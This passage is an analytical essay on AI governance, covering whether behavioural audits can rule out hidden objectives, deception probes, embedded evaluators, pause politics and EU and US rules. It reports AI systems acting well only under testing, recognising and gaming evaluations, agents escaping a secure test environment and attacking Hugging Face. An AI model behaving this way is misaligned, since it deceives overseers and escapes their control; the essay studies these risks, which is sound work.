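Better drafting of the rules would not make the hardest claims about a model verifiable. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (May 2026), Seth and Sankarapu take the earlier worry that a model may behave well only while it is being tested and apply it to current laws. They argue that no amount of watching a model's behaviour can show that it lacks a hidden objective.

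More testing may not help an inspector judge whether a model has a hidden objective. Suppose the inspector thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it does. If such a model would behave perfectly in every test, a clean record is equally likely with or without a hidden objective, and the estimate should stay at 10 percent. If the tests would expose it half the time, a clean record lowers the estimate to about 5 percent. The value of the record depends on how often tests would expose a deceptive model, and the inspector can't learn that from the record.

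Seth and Sankarapu think behavioural tests can establish that a model has a particular ability, or that its bias stays within a stated limit. They object to using the same evidence to show that something is absent, such as deception or the early signs of a loss of control.

To compare this with actual rules, they ranked the access an inspector might have in five levels. The lowest is asking the model questions and reading its answers. The next three are, in order, reading the developer's documents, examining some of the model's internal activity, and having the full weights and training data. The highest is the privileged access of a state. For each rule, they compared the access an inspector would need to check the claims it concerns with the access independent inspectors normally get. They call the difference the audit gap.

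Seth and Sankarapu applied this to seven main cases: Article 55, SB 53, Singapore's AI Verify, South Korea's AI Basic Act, India's AI guidelines, the Council of Europe's AI convention, and the OECD's 2019 recommendation, which served as a baseline. AI Verify combines software tests with a questionnaire, and mostly covers things that tests can show, such as robustness to specified inputs. It got the best rating, partly green, meaning that outsiders can routinely check claims of that kind. SB 53 was rated red, because checking its claims about catastrophic risk would take access that outsiders don't generally have. The other five were amber, meaning that outsiders could partly check the claims if companies gave them more access under controlled conditions.

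The ratings are less convincing than the argument behind them. Seth and Sankarapu treat SB 53 as requiring developers to establish that their models have no hidden objectives, but the law requires them only to describe their approach and summarise their assessments. They grant that a company can comply with the law while the gap remains. So "demands" in their title is too strong, at least for California. They have a better example in another part of the EU law, under which the people who oversee certain AI systems are expected to "correctly interpret" the output. The law doesn't specify how anyone would check that they had. Seth and Sankarapu also wrongly state that SB 53 has no civil penalties. By their own account, they checked only four of the 21 rules they list against the legal text, and the ratings partly reflect their judgement about what access inspectors should have.

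The claim about hidden objectives does not depend on whether any government has passed a law. If anything, the weakness of SB 53 supports the objectors, because legislators avoided requiring the impossible by not requiring proof.

### Looking inside the model

If behaviour can't settle the question, inspectors might examine the model's internal workings. An international panel chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) that all methods for assessing and reducing risk had limitations, and that techniques for explaining why a model produces a given output were "severely limited". The latest edition, from February 2026, warned that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models more often recognised when they were being tested and exploited loopholes in the tests.

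Some methods have improved a great deal. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment with a linear probe, a simple statistical tool that uses a model's internal activity to classify its responses as honest or deceptive. It caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses and raised a false alarm on only 1 percent of honest ones. But when deception is rare, most alarms are still false. If 10 responses in 10,000 are deceptive, the probe catches nearly all of them and also flags about 100 honest ones, so only about one alarm in eleven is real. An engineer can investigate all 110, but a regulator who penalised a company on the strength of one alarm would usually be wrong.

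Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial in which a company would make a specific claim, such as that its model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. The company would support the claim with a probe, an experiment that disables parts of the model to see whether the refusals stop, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent inspector would repeat all three on secure hardware. Seth and Sankarapu estimate that inspectors could already do some of this with models of up to 70 billion parameters, but could not run the full set of experiments on the largest models, which worry people most. They also concede that a company might train a model to produce whatever internal pattern the inspectors look for.

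Anthropic had been the main exception to a trend among the largest companies away from trying to explain models completely, but it later moved in the same direction. Jack Lindsey's "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026) announced that the company's team would concentrate on safety work that could produce results within 18 months, since a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Translating a model's internal activity into text was going better, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A regulator therefore has little reason to accept them as proof of safety.

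### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026, companies began giving outsiders much more access. Anthropic announced in "An update on independent evaluators" (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access like that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Transluce and Goodfire, which study how models work internally. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays ("Our first phase of embedded assessments", November 2026).

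How much this achieves depends on the scope. For the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities as early as May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had handled the problem, which are the questions a regulator would most want to answer. An evaluator who works in the company's offices for months, and whose reports it can't veto, is much more likely to notice when the company skips a test or ignores a warning.

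Such evaluators could therefore supply the evidence needed to enforce SB 53, which penalises companies for breaking their own frameworks and for making misleading statements about them. But the law doesn't require companies to admit these evaluators, only to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties. Its whistleblower protections cover a company's employees who work on risk, so they probably don't cover METR's employees. Bank examiners, by contrast, work for the government and have legal powers that a bank can't negotiate away.

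Even with full access, a METR employee could not show that an Anthropic model has no hidden objective. Anthropic's own researchers can examine any part of its models, and they can't show this either.

### What a government could show a court

Anthropic had been privately circulating a bill in the US Congress that raises this difficulty in practice. Politico published the bill on 16 October 2026. Under it, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash" (The Next Web, October 2026). Evaluators who tested models would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

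Under such a law, the government's best evidence would probably be a test showing that a model has a dangerous ability. Some evidence of this kind is now very strong. In "GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy", the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. But the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. A company's lawyer would point out that customers get the model with its safeguards on, and ask why the government thinks a catastrophe is imminent.

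A past incident would help more, because it shows what a model did outside a laboratory. The Hugging Face attack would have been powerful evidence that OpenAI had lost control of its agents. But it caused limited financial harm and injured nobody, so a judge would still have to infer a future catastrophe from a small incident. California officials had declined to treat the attack even as a reportable incident, a much easier standard to meet.

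The government would have almost no evidence of a hidden objective. If the inspector thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has one, most people would consider that an absurdly high risk to take with a system that might cause a catastrophe. But the government would lose if the court applied the ordinary civil standard, which asks whether something is more likely than not. It would probably win only after the model had revealed its objective by causing the kind of harm the bill is supposed to prevent.

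Moving the burden of proof to the company, as drug regulation does, would keep the model off the market without producing better evidence. For the most dangerous models, the outcome therefore depends on who has to prove what, and the burden of proof in Anthropic's draft favoured release.

Legislators could also let an official stop a model for a reason that is easy to establish. From January 2027, no large developer may operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file, which a clerk can check quickly. A law could also bar developers from operating a model if they skip a promised test, refuse access to evaluators or leave model weights poorly protected. None of these failures shows that a model is dangerous, but a judge could rule on them without deciding what a safe model is.

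The broad form of the objection, that rules had to wait for a theory of safety, has failed, because governments wrote rules about disclosure, security and broken promises that officials can check. Ziosi defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for stricter laws, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. There is still very little evidence that these rules have made any model safer. The narrower form, that nobody could certify the safety of a system much more capable than its examiners, has held up for a decade. OpenAI, Anthropic and their evaluators know far more about their models than anyone did in 2016, but they still couldn't certify such a system's safety to a regulator.

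## Whether companies and governments have held back AI development since 2023

As the objectors stated it in 2021 and 2022, their pessimism about coordination was hard to test, because almost anything short of a worldwide halt could have counted as confirmation. It is easier to check as four predictions:

- Companies and states will sign statements about the danger, but nothing that limits what they build.
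- A developer that promises to hold back alone will drop the promise when its rivals carry on.
- Other groups will match the leading developer within about two years.
- Governments will not respond to a warning shot by restraining development.

Nobody published this list at the time. Yudkowsky supplied the two-year figure and Soares the doubt about warning shots. The prediction about broken promises follows most directly from the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a team is likely to lose if it takes precautions that its rivals skip.

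### Letters and declarations

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also asked governments to force the companies to stop if they didn't do so quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Russell, Bengio and Elon Musk.

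No leading developer paused in response to the letter. Google kept training its Gemini models, Anthropic released Claude 2 in July, and Musk announced a new AI company the same month. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time, but he also complained that the letter lacked technical detail about what to pause. This outcome was easy for the pessimists to predict, because the letter offered no way to check whether developers had paused, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed it.

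In October 2025 the same institute organised a shorter and much more demanding statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported building it. More than 100,000 people signed, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The heads of the leading companies again did not sign. The signatures show that opposition to superintelligence crosses political lines, but very few signatories controlled any AI development.

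Governments held four main summits on AI between November 2023 and February 2026. The best-known document from each is below.

| Document | Who signed | Limit on development |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, plus the European Union | None; they agreed to identify and study the risks together |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu | Voluntary; each promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below its own thresholds |
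| Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China; the United States and Britain refused | None |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | None |

Of these meetings, only Seoul produced a promise to hold back. Each company would set its own thresholds and judge its own models, and nobody could penalise it for breaking the promise. The hosts of the Paris meeting shifted the emphasis toward investment and public benefit, and Anthropic complained afterwards that several topics, including the risks of AI, needed greater focus and urgency.

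Countries wrote one binding treaty on AI in these years, the Council of Europe's convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and doesn't limit how capable an AI may be. So the pessimists have been right about binding limits. The summits are weaker evidence that states *couldn't* agree on such limits, because no major government proposed them.

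### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It was a real commitment by the two governments whose cooperation matters most, but it required little of them. As Anders Sandberg has remarked, things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them, and neither government had shown any wish to hand the decision to a machine.

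At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former US officials thought the talks would serve American interests by giving Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. In July, five people familiar with the matter said the talks would take place in September, according to AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026).

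The September exchange took place during trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes it as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Diplomats often use such language for meetings at which they disagreed. Neither government has announced a joint limit on AI development since.

According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought the easiest agreement between the two countries would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons. A harder step would be for both to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would be a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves. He compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles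 while leaving each side its deterrent.

The comparison with Cold War arms control helps explain why rival countries might agree to slow AI development, since each gives up little if both slow down a little at the same time. It is less helpful on how to verify such an agreement, because American and Soviet analysts could count each other's missile silos in satellite photographs, which can't show how fast an AI model is improving. Checking compliance with a speed limit would probably require inspectors inside data centres or AI companies.

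### A promise withdrawn

Anthropic's first safety framework, published in September 2023, committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models if it could not meet its safety requirements in time. The company removed this commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. Under the new version, the company would still delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

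OpenAI had added a similar exception to its framework in April 2025, allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

This is the most direct evidence since 2023 for the pessimists' view. A company founded by people worried about safety made a unilateral promise, kept it for about two and a half years, and dropped it for the reason the race model would suggest. This also makes the Seoul commitments look fragile, because they depended on companies' own frameworks. However, a company that drops a promise to pause might still pause, and later in the year both companies did hold some work back.

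### Four leaders in favour of slowing down

In April 2026 Grace asked what would stop Altman, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis if they decided they wanted a mutual pause. Five months later they came close to testing this.

Pressure to slow development had been growing inside the companies. In July, senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asking the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September, accusing it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives".

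On 12 September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow their improvement of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He was worried partly by the Hugging Face attack, and thought a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis responded favourably the same day.

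All four men on Grace's list had now said publicly that they favoured slowing down, but they had not agreed on how much, when to start or how to check on one another. The measure Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted at once was to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing a standards body that would test models before release, but Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, noted that these discussions had begun earlier, after Hassabis proposed such a body in July.

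Critics questioned Anthropic's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and he asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Olson (2026) called distrust of the industry, including its safety advocates, the critical barrier to oversight.

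The suspicion is reasonable, because a leading company keeps its lead if it persuades everyone to slow down but loses some of it if it slows down alone. Anthropic's behaviour over the next few months is therefore better evidence of its sincerity than the essay is.

### The lawsuit against agreeing

Amodei had foreseen that competitors who agreed to offer customers a worse or later product might break antitrust law, so he asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting.

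Six days after the essay, four AI chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They seek to represent paying subscribers nationwide. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) describes their argument that the companies agreed on 12 September to coordinate a slowdown, which would make the subscriptions less valuable.

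The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. In their view, the law forbids companies to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability" (complaint, quoted in Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Competition punishes a company that slows down alone, so they would prohibit the kind of restraint that might last. They also don't object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption, which would give companies a legal way to slow down together if Congress were willing.

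The antitrust case may be weak, because a court will want evidence of an agreement, and several executives can praise the same essay without having agreed to anything. But a company that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damage it caused, so its lawyers may advise it to stay away from a meeting even if they don't expect to lose.

Trump, whose administration would have to support an antitrust waiver, rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". This partly answered Grace's question, since even leaders who wanted to slow down together would need either permission from a hostile government or a willingness to risk antitrust damages. Yudkowsky's prediction was correct, though his arguments about proliferation in 2021 and 2022 gave antitrust law little weight.

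### Six weeks at Anthropic

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of data. He wanted at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and he said no incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic had also moved more than 100 technical employees away from work that makes its models more capable.

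Readers of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) argued about whether the pause was genuine. One suggested that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining other models and already planned to use the time and computing power for the next stage of their training. Another answered that an insider would expose such a public deception. The METR staff who now have employee-like access to Anthropic might also notice, although checking on a pause isn't necessarily part of their job.

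Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, tried to explain why Anthropic would ask everyone to slow down without stopping by itself. If Anthropic thought the chance of a good outcome was about 80 percent when it led and only 60 percent when another company did, dropping out would make a good outcome less likely. The numbers are the commenter's. The reasoning is consistent, but every company can use it. If four companies each believe they are the safest, at least three are wrong, but all four will keep going.

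Amodei seems to regard voluntary delay as insufficient. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five of them, and the fourth is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

### How close the followers are

Yudkowsky had expected a dangerous technology to spread from its first developer to several others in about two years, but the present gap between developers is shorter. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one measure, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4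 to 14.

Many of the best Chinese models have open weights. Anyone can download them, run them privately and train away their safeguards, and no company can recall them. For these models, the gap is also roughly how long a capability takes to reach anyone with enough computing power.

In 2021, two years was a sensible guess for how long others would take to match a leading AI model. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, and it took about two years for a language model of similar size to become freely available to download. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of a comparable model, R1, just four months later. Soon afterwards, Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five companies in the United States had been able to make models at or near the frontier, and that one in China now could too.

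A leader that waits delays the frontier by the length of its wait or by its head start over the nearest group that carries on, whichever is shorter, because a follower that catches up can then advance the frontier itself. The table shows how much a one-year wait would delay the frontier if American companies were three months apart, China were nine months behind, and the next country were two years behind. The two-year figure is invented.

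| Who waits for a year | Nearest group that carries on | Delay to the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| One American company | Another American company, 3 months behind | 3 months |
| All American companies | A Chinese company, 9 months behind | 9 months |
| American and Chinese companies | A company elsewhere, 24 months behind | 12 months |

On these assumptions, Anthropic's six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead, which explains why Amodei called it "very substantial". The same assumptions imply that a longer pause by one company would achieve little, but that an American pause could still gain several months.

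Benchmarks may make the gap between Chinese and American models look smaller than it is. A developer can train a model to do well on familiar tests without matching the leader at unfamiliar work, and the American companies have stronger models that they haven't released. RogerDearnaley thought Chinese companies had recently begun to fall behind because American ones had made distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) harder. Yudkowsky's two-year prediction was too optimistic for ordinary frontier capabilities, but it remains untested in the case he cared about most, because nobody has yet built an AI that could destroy the world.

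### Restraint imposed on a rival

The strictest limits on AI development since 2022 are those the United States has tried to impose on China. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it tightened the rules a year later. American chipmakers lost sales in a very large market, which showed that the government would accept an economic cost to slow AI development in another country.

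The US government has not restricted chip sales to China consistently. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip far more powerful than those the earlier rules allowed, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. In September 2026, Anthropic's public policy chief was still asking the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China. She made this request the same day Amodei called for countries to coordinate on safety, including with authoritarian governments.

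Requests for export controls and for mutual restraint can fit together. A country with fewer chips has more to gain from an agreement, and a larger American lead would leave more time for caution. The requests can also conflict, because Chinese officials have less reason to trust a proposal for mutual restraint from a country already trying to restrain China. Export controls restrain a rival, so they are not evidence of joint restraint.

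A company can distil a stronger model by sending it many questions and training its own model to give similar answers. This requires access to the stronger model, which chip controls do not prevent. Razdan (2026) reported in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* that by July 2026 the United States had accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of improperly using Anthropic's models, and Chinese companies were declining to meet advisers to the US Congress who were on a fact-finding trip. After some US officials raised the possibility of sanctions, China's commerce ministry said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and called them a form of "AI hegemony", according to People's Daily's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026).

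Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use by competitors in their terms of service. If Chinese companies rely on it heavily, an American pause would be safer than it looks, and China being close behind would be a weaker reason to keep racing. Chinese companies would soon have no newer American models to learn from and would have to advance by themselves. If that halved their speed, they would need 18 months to close a nine-month gap, and American companies could pause for a year without losing the lead. If distillation matters less, Chinese companies would close the gap sooner.

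### Soares's test, repeated

Soares argued in 2022 that governments which couldn't ban gain-of-function research after COVID would not restrain AI after a warning shot. The United States has since done part of what he thought it wouldn't. On 5 May 2025 Trump signed an executive order that ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. It also suspended such funding within the United States until the White House science office wrote a new policy, which the office failed to do by its 120-day deadline.

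The order is far short of a worldwide ban, because it applies only to federal money and doesn't bind other governments. A company or foundation can still pay for the same experiments. But it is a much larger step than anything Soares could point to in 2022, and it weakens his claim that governments had learned approximately nothing from the pandemic.

The order came just over five years after the pandemic began. That is close to the six to ten years that campaigners expect a significant reform to take, according to one of Soares's commenters. It also depended on who was in power, since Trump's administration had embraced the theory that the virus came from a Chinese laboratory. The order therefore supports a different pessimism from Soares's. Governments can act on a warning shot, but if they take five years, a Chinese company that starts nine months behind could have time to close that gap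 several times over.

### The incidents of 2026

The Hugging Face attack was as good a warning shot as anyone in 2022 could have expected, because it was public and clearly caused by an AI, and it injured nobody. Companies reacted first. OpenAI slowed development of Astra in August because of its hacking abilities, and in late September Fortune reported that the company was pausing training for a second time after its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment. According to ABC News, OpenAI also put off selling shares to the public that year while it worked on safety. These responses support the readers who told Soares that a warning shot might influence companies even if governments ignored it.

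The US government's response is harder to judge. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei was already arguing in June that an executive order by Trump should go further and require tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. In August the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026), Siegler thought this could in effect slow developers down, though he noted that nobody had formally agreed to a pause. The plan came within weeks of OpenAI's admission that its agents were responsible for the attack, but it also followed a year of rapid progress in AI hacking, so the attack may not have been the cause. In September Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger.

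Vetting can delay a release without limiting what a company trains or uses internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so a rule about release would not have stopped them.

Criminals' use of AI gives governments a different kind of warning. In September Amodei listed the misuse of AI for cyberattacks among its serious risks, but governments can respond to such attacks by fixing their computers instead of restricting AI. If later attacks use abilities that ordinary precautions can't stop, any open models behind them will already be in circulation.

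So far, the incidents have changed what companies do more than what the law requires. Only a few months have passed, which is too little time to say that governments will not act. Governments have failed by Soares's standard, which was a measure on the scale of a ban, but people who expected them to ignore the danger entirely were wrong.

### Signatures in Westminster

Some campaigners thought that pessimists had never properly tested whether politicians would listen. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, tested this by writing to members of Parliament without any introduction. By early 2025 it had obtained 60 meetings and persuaded 20 of the people it met to sign a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* presents this one-in-three success rate as evidence that people who dismissed governance were badly mistaken about what was possible.

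By May 2026 the campaign had grown to 125 signatories after more than 160 meetings, and in July Fortune (2026) reported more than 125. Of the 125, 93 sat in the Westminster Parliament, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. The signatories in the Commons made up roughly 7 percent of its members. Between the two counts, the campaign added about one signature for each further meeting. A few of those signatures came from constituents' emails, and later signatories may have found it easier to join colleagues than to go first.

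The numbers are good evidence that a small group can get politicians to discuss superintelligence and take a public position on it, but they can't show how Parliament as a whole would respond. People who accept a meeting about the dangers of AI are more likely than their colleagues to be worried already, and signing a statement is much easier than voting against one's own party. A politician could also sign ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* and still oppose an international treaty to stop frontier development, such as the one MIRI proposes. The statement warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and calls on Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI, but it doesn't call for a halt.

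The British government maintained that existing rules were sufficient even after more than 100 parliamentarians had signed a call for binding rules, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel then introduced a private member's bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time.

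## Whether early rules fixed mistaken ideas in place

Britain has no frontier AI law, but the European Union and the United States started writing rules early enough to test the fear that early rules would lock in mistaken ideas.

### How general-purpose models got into the EU's AI Act

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act that classified AI systems by use. It would have banned a few uses, placed heavy duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and required some transparency for others. The AI100 panel had recommended much the same approach in 2016. Its main weakness, already apparent from GPT-3, was that general-purpose models have no single use, and the proposal contained little about them.

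The Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, included new provisions on general-purpose AI in its common position of December 2022, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*. People worried about AI catastrophe discussed an early version of those amendments in a forum thread headed *How do they define general purpose AI systems?* One participant was pleased that an important government was considering rules for general AI at all. Another thought that, given the definition, the new section would be no more relevant to aligning AGI than the rules for narrow systems.

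*General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* recounts that ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, while legislators were still debating the Commission's text. The European Parliament responded with layered rules and specific duties for companies that build "foundation models". France, Germany and Italy wanted to replace these with codes of conduct. Negotiators settled the issue in the first 22 hours of their final talks in December 2023, and Agence Europe reported that the Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed.

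The EU corrected the biggest omission in its first draft of the AI Act before the Act became law in 2024. This was partly luck, because legislators were still negotiating the bill when the technology changed. If the Act had passed in 2022, they would have needed to amend it, though they later passed a substantial amendment in about eight months.

EU lawmakers kept the AI Act's 2021 categories and added a chapter on general-purpose models. Old ideas can survive this way, because adding a chapter is easier than reopening those already agreed on. But nobody has yet shown that the older categories are a mistake, and a hiring program that discriminates does harm whether or not it runs on a general-purpose model.

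### What 10^25 operations measures

Under Article 51 of the Act, a model counts as having "high impact capabilities", and so as posing systemic risk, if its training took a total of more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Engineers commonly estimate that training takes six operations per parameter (a number the model learns) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. By that estimate, a model with 400 billion parameters reaches the threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens. Ten thousand chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would perform that many operations in about a month.

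The threshold is based on the computation used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. If better methods halve the computation needed each year, a developer in 2026 could match a 2023 model trained with 10^25 operations by using about 1.25 × 10^24, and the new model would fall below the threshold. As chips get cheaper, more unremarkable models exceed the threshold. It also excludes the computation a model uses while answering questions, which can greatly improve its answers.

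The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within a few months. Under Article 51, it must do so when better methods or hardware make a change necessary. According to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), the threshold already looked outdated by July 2025. France and Germany wanted it raised to spare their own companies, and Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. In April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to a revision, although Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

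The threshold is the closest thing in the Act to lock-in. Many people think it is out of date, and the Commission can change it alone but had not done so in nearly three years. Critics do not all agree on whether to raise it, which would spare ordinary models, or lower it to keep up with better methods. A threshold that is somewhat too low mostly creates paperwork for companies. If it is too high, the Commission can still designate dangerous models that fall below it, case by case, if it notices them.

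### A postponement six days before the deadline

Most duties for high-risk systems were to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit decisions, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies not to treat this as a broad pause. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* nevertheless calls the deal the first significant rollback of EU digital regulation, and attributes an exemption for machinery to lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz.

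The EU had also run out of time to write technical standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies to specify in detail what high-risk systems must do. They missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Legislators had passed the duties assuming that engineers would soon be able to specify them. This is a milder form of the problem Russell described in 2019, and it arose with ordinary software rather than superintelligence.

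The postponement is only weak evidence that AI rules are easy to reverse, because the duties had never applied. No court had interpreted them, and few officials owed their jobs to enforcing them. Legislators also kept the ideas behind them. They added some exemptions but mostly changed the dates, so in December 2027 companies will start complying with categories that the Commission drew up in 2021. A better test would be whether legislators change a category that turns out badly after companies have spent a few years complying with it.

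The Omnibus did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its developer (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Whether it can use these powers well is less certain. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff that summer, or roughly one person per model if thirty models pass the threshold (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

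By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, how these affected Europe, and what they had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter, which Russell joined, urging the EU to impose fines and remove models from the market if necessary. The letter pointed out that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations. On this evidence, the high-risk rules were easy to postpone, while the rules for general-purpose models survived but may be enforced too weakly to matter.

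### American rules that did not last

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A rule with a 5 percent chance of repeal each year would have only about a 6 percent chance of being repealed that soon. But an executive order is the easiest kind of rule to undo, because a new president can revoke it with a signature, so its early repeal is weak evidence about how long a statute would last.

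Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it could therefore give the public a false sense of security. His objection was much like the early critics' argument about mistaken categories. Yet a year later he signed SB 53, which also relies on a threshold of 10^26 operations. He evidently found the threshold acceptable when the duties attached to it were lighter.

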